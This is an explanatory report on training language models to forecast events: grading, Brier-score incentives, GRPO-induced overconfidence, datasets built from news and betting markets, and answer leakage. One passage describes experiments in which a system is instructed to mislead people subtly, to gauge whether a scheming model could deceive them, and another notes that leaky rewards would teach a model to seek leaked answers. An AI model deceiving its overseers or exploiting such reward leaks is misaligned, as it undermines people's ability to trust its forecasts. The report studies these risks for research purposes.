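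*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a stricter grading procedure for research-level mathematics that cut wrong acceptances of ordinary-language proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also rejected more correct proofs and agreed with human graders no more often overall. The procedure may still be better for training, since Egashira and colleagues found that wrongly rejecting answers mostly delays learning, while wrongly accepting them can ruin it. But if a model proves a hard theorem only once in a thousand attempts, a strict grader may reject the only proof the model could have learned from.

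## Labels from later events: training on forecasting questions

Trained graders are least dependable on work that nobody knows how to judge. For a question about the future, the outcome provides the label. Nobody knows in June who will win an election in November, but by December anyone can look it up, and the label is just as reliable if every expert guessed wrong. Developers usually ask a model about events that happened after its training data ended, so that they don't have to wait for the answers.

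### Finnveden's proposals

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argued for training on forecasting questions on a large scale. In this plan, one AI system writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the next day's paper and record what happened. The number of labels depends on computing power instead of human effort, so the method should improve as computing gets cheaper. Finnveden's main doubt was whether the models of 2024 were good enough to do this easily.

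Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues have since built such a system, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The system wrote 1,499 questions and found the answers several months later. They estimate that about 96% of its questions are clear and checkable, a higher rate than on Metaculus, a forecasting site with human-written questions.

Finnveden expects the training method to depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. There is enough data about tomorrow's news for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. There is less data for events one to twelve months away, so developers would have models try different ways of reasoning, see which give better forecasts, and train models to use those. Beyond a year, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on, much as Ought had feared, so people would have to judge the reasoning.

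People could learn how to judge AI advice about the distant future by practicing on questions that resolve within a year. Researchers might show them an AI system's arguments from analogy on some questions and its arguments from past frequencies on others, then see which made their forecasts more accurate. They would also instruct a system to mislead people as subtly as it could. If people ended up with terrible forecasts without noticing, developers should assume that a scheming model could fool them about the distant future too. Finnveden wants these experiments to start early because researchers can't easily rerun them on old questions, whose answers people already know. The plan assumes that the kinds of arguments that improve forecasts over months also improve them over years, which no experiment has yet tested.

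### One outcome says little about a probability

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The average scores for an accurate forecast and an overconfident one are

forecast 0.7: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

forecast 1.0: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0 − 1)² = 0.30

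Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% has the best average score. But when the event happens, an overconfident forecast of 100% scores 0 and the accurate one scores 0.09. The overconfident forecast therefore scores better on a single question 70% of the time.

More questions correct this, and larger mistakes need fewer questions. If the true chance is p, forecasting f adds (f − p)² to the average score, so when p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.8 scores only 0.01 worse on average than a forecast of 0.7. The table shows how often each overconfident forecast is still ahead of the accurate one after a given number of independent questions, all with a true chance of 0.7.

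| Questions | Forecast of 1.0 ahead | Forecast of 0.8 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 30 | 3% | 28% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 11% |

Real events are not independent, so a developer needs more questions than this suggests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that one presidential election can settle many questions about the following year. A forecaster that bets on one winner and answers the other questions accordingly has a good chance of topping a benchmark.

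Extra rollouts don't help, because all the rollouts on a question share the same outcome. They nearly always get different rewards, though, since even forecasts of 0.70 and 0.72 have different Brier scores. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that it could therefore train with groups of only eight rollouts. Forecasting questions almost never drop out of training as solved or hopeless, but the reward on any one of them may favour the wrong rollout.

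Standard GRPO makes this worse because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group has two rollouts, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 1.0, with the negative Brier score as the reward. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, the overconfident rollout's advantage is +0.045 when the event happens and −0.255 when it doesn't. The average is −0.045, so training discourages it. Dividing by the standard deviation changes those advantages to +1 and −1, however large the gap between the two forecasts' scores. The average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

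### Training on a betting market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When they left out the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese or wrote gibberish, so they added penalties for both.

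They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet money on events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and supplied news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order and only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes. A second experiment added 100,000 machine-written questions.

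The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The last column shows calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

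The trained model overtook o1, which was probably far larger, and closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation, it made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions where the market price was close to 50%.

### Making questions from news

Betting markets have a limited supply of questions, and on a yes-or-no question a model that reasons badly can often guess correctly and be rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues instead had a language model write questions from news articles, with short answers such as a name or a place. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, came from the article. A second language model checked the questions and removed most of them.

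| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Clear, about the future and answered by the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Given-away answers removed | 150,500 |
| Answer of a suitable type, not a number | 62,279 |
| Resolved since the start of 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer in the title, background or rules. The second model rewrote those passages, and a text search caught what it missed. Removing these answers was essential, because training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters gave better results than training on 30,000 that had only had their answers removed from the text.

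The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. The reward is an adapted Brier score: 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On hard questions, this rewards guessing very little. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with q = 0.1, scores 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with q = 0 scores 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a point for every right answer, which raises the average score for the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose, and calibration did not get worse.

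The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion parameters. On 302 new questions, it had a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model and higher accuracy than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same training raised a Llama model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. OpenForecaster8B's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely on non-forecasting tests of facts and science.

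### Results from 2026

Smaller sets of questions have since produced large gains. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 questions about events days to weeks ahead, generated from news. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error halved.

Some of that improvement may come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the original model was hardly forecasting. In one Metaculus tournament, only 18.8% of the proposed events happened. Forecasting 18.8% every time on questions with that rate would improve the score to about 0.15. The paper doesn't compare its model with a constant forecast of this kind.

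Mantic did make that comparison when it trained OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on about 10,000 questions. On the scale it used, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% every time scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Without Mantic's prepared research on each question and its forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

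In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model does its own research during training, with up to three web searches per question. The researchers trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions and hid the market price, because every model that could see the price mostly copied it. On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256, which the paper presents as a win over the frontier models tested. But both scores, and those of the other frontier models, are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard by design, since the researchers had dropped those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market still scored 0.189. Calibration error clearly improved, falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

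Better calibration may not need reinforcement learning. A developer can also fit a formula that adjusts a finished model's probabilities, for instance by moving them all closer to 50%. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for comparing the two approaches with the same model, data and compute.

### How the answers leak

All of these systems trained on events that had already happened, which works only if no information from after the question's date reaches the model. Search engines are the most obvious way for such information to leak in. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the phrase became associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

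El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. The filter let through a page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41%. Some sites had updated old articles, such as a 2016 article about North Korea that carried a link to a report of a missile launch in 2023. A page can also leak the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024. On 93 questions, a model had a Brier score of 0.108 when given strongly leaking pages and 0.242 when given only clean pages, which was no better than with no pages.

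Leaks like these inflate test scores, but they are worse in training because the reward would teach the model to look for them. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of search engines, and excluded anything from the month before a question resolved. Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, filtered pages by date and had another model inspect each result.

The model's training data can also contain the answer, because its official cutoff date is only approximate. GPT-4o normally answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues gave it a cutoff of November 2023, a month later than the official one, it gave the day and place of their meeting that November. This may have been a guess, since the press had discussed the visit in October. It is safer to use only events after the model's release.

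The existence of a question can also reveal its answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021. A model given it in 2025, in a set of resolved questions, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set, and at least 10% in another, give away their answers in this way. Questions written from news articles have a related fault, because the news reports what happened. If the question is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, the answer is probably yes, because nobody would have thought to ask in advance. On one set of this type, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

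### Waiting for the distant future

Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes most of these leaks, but training then has to wait for the answers. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the wait to a day. Each evening their system asked a model 500 questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84–85°F, and stored its attempts. The following evening it looked up the answers, computed the rewards and updated the model. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. But the system discarded about 36% of the questions because they had no answer on time. Some of those events had been postponed or cancelled, so the training data may include too few planned events that don't happen on schedule.

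A one-day delay is too short for questions about next year. Backtesting can only cover the time since the model's training data ended. If that was ten months ago, events a year past the cutoff haven't happened yet. Chandak and colleagues note that their question set will also lose its value as developers move to newer models, whose training data already contains the answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, suggest adding older events that the model recalls poorly. Finnveden suggests training capable models only on text from before some date 3, 30 or even 300 years ago, then asking them about everything since. There is too little old text for the longest spans, so modern models would have to generate more of it without leaking information from after the cutoff date.

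Paleka and colleagues add that training itself shortens the time span of the forecasts. A model that trains on questions in date order has already learned something about March when it forecasts April, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. If the order is random, it may learn who won an election before it has to forecast the primaries. Chandak and colleagues compared the two orders and found no notable difference, at least on their near-term questions.

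Whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting is still unclear. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter model beat the general model GLM-5.3 on short-range forecasts, 56.4 to 48.9, but lost on long-range ones, 52.3 to 57.4. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 models on a simulated world of cities, treasuries and territory. More capable models forecast better at the shortest range (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67) but worse seven steps ahead (−0.42). So general ability doesn't guarantee skill at long range, and training on questions about the next day's news might not either.

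Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts of events as late as 2028 without waiting for the outcomes, by checking whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of either one alone. This check doesn't measure accuracy, since consistent forecasts can all be wrong. The researchers report a 44% improvement on one measure of consistency and 19% on another. Their blog post, *OpenForecaster*, gives overall improvements of only 15% and 4%, and shows that the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to one.

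Developers can also avoid the delay by rewarding the reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains an agent with a rubric that penalises it for changing its probability without evidence. With one training algorithm, an agent that kept a running record of its beliefs had a Brier score of 0.151, against 0.197 for one that didn't. With GRPO, the scores were much closer, at 0.176 and 0.179. The agents that kept a record had also received extra training on examples beforehand. This kind of reward is available immediately, even for a question about 2040. But a grader has to decide which changes the evidence supports, and developers can check its decisions only against events that have already happened.
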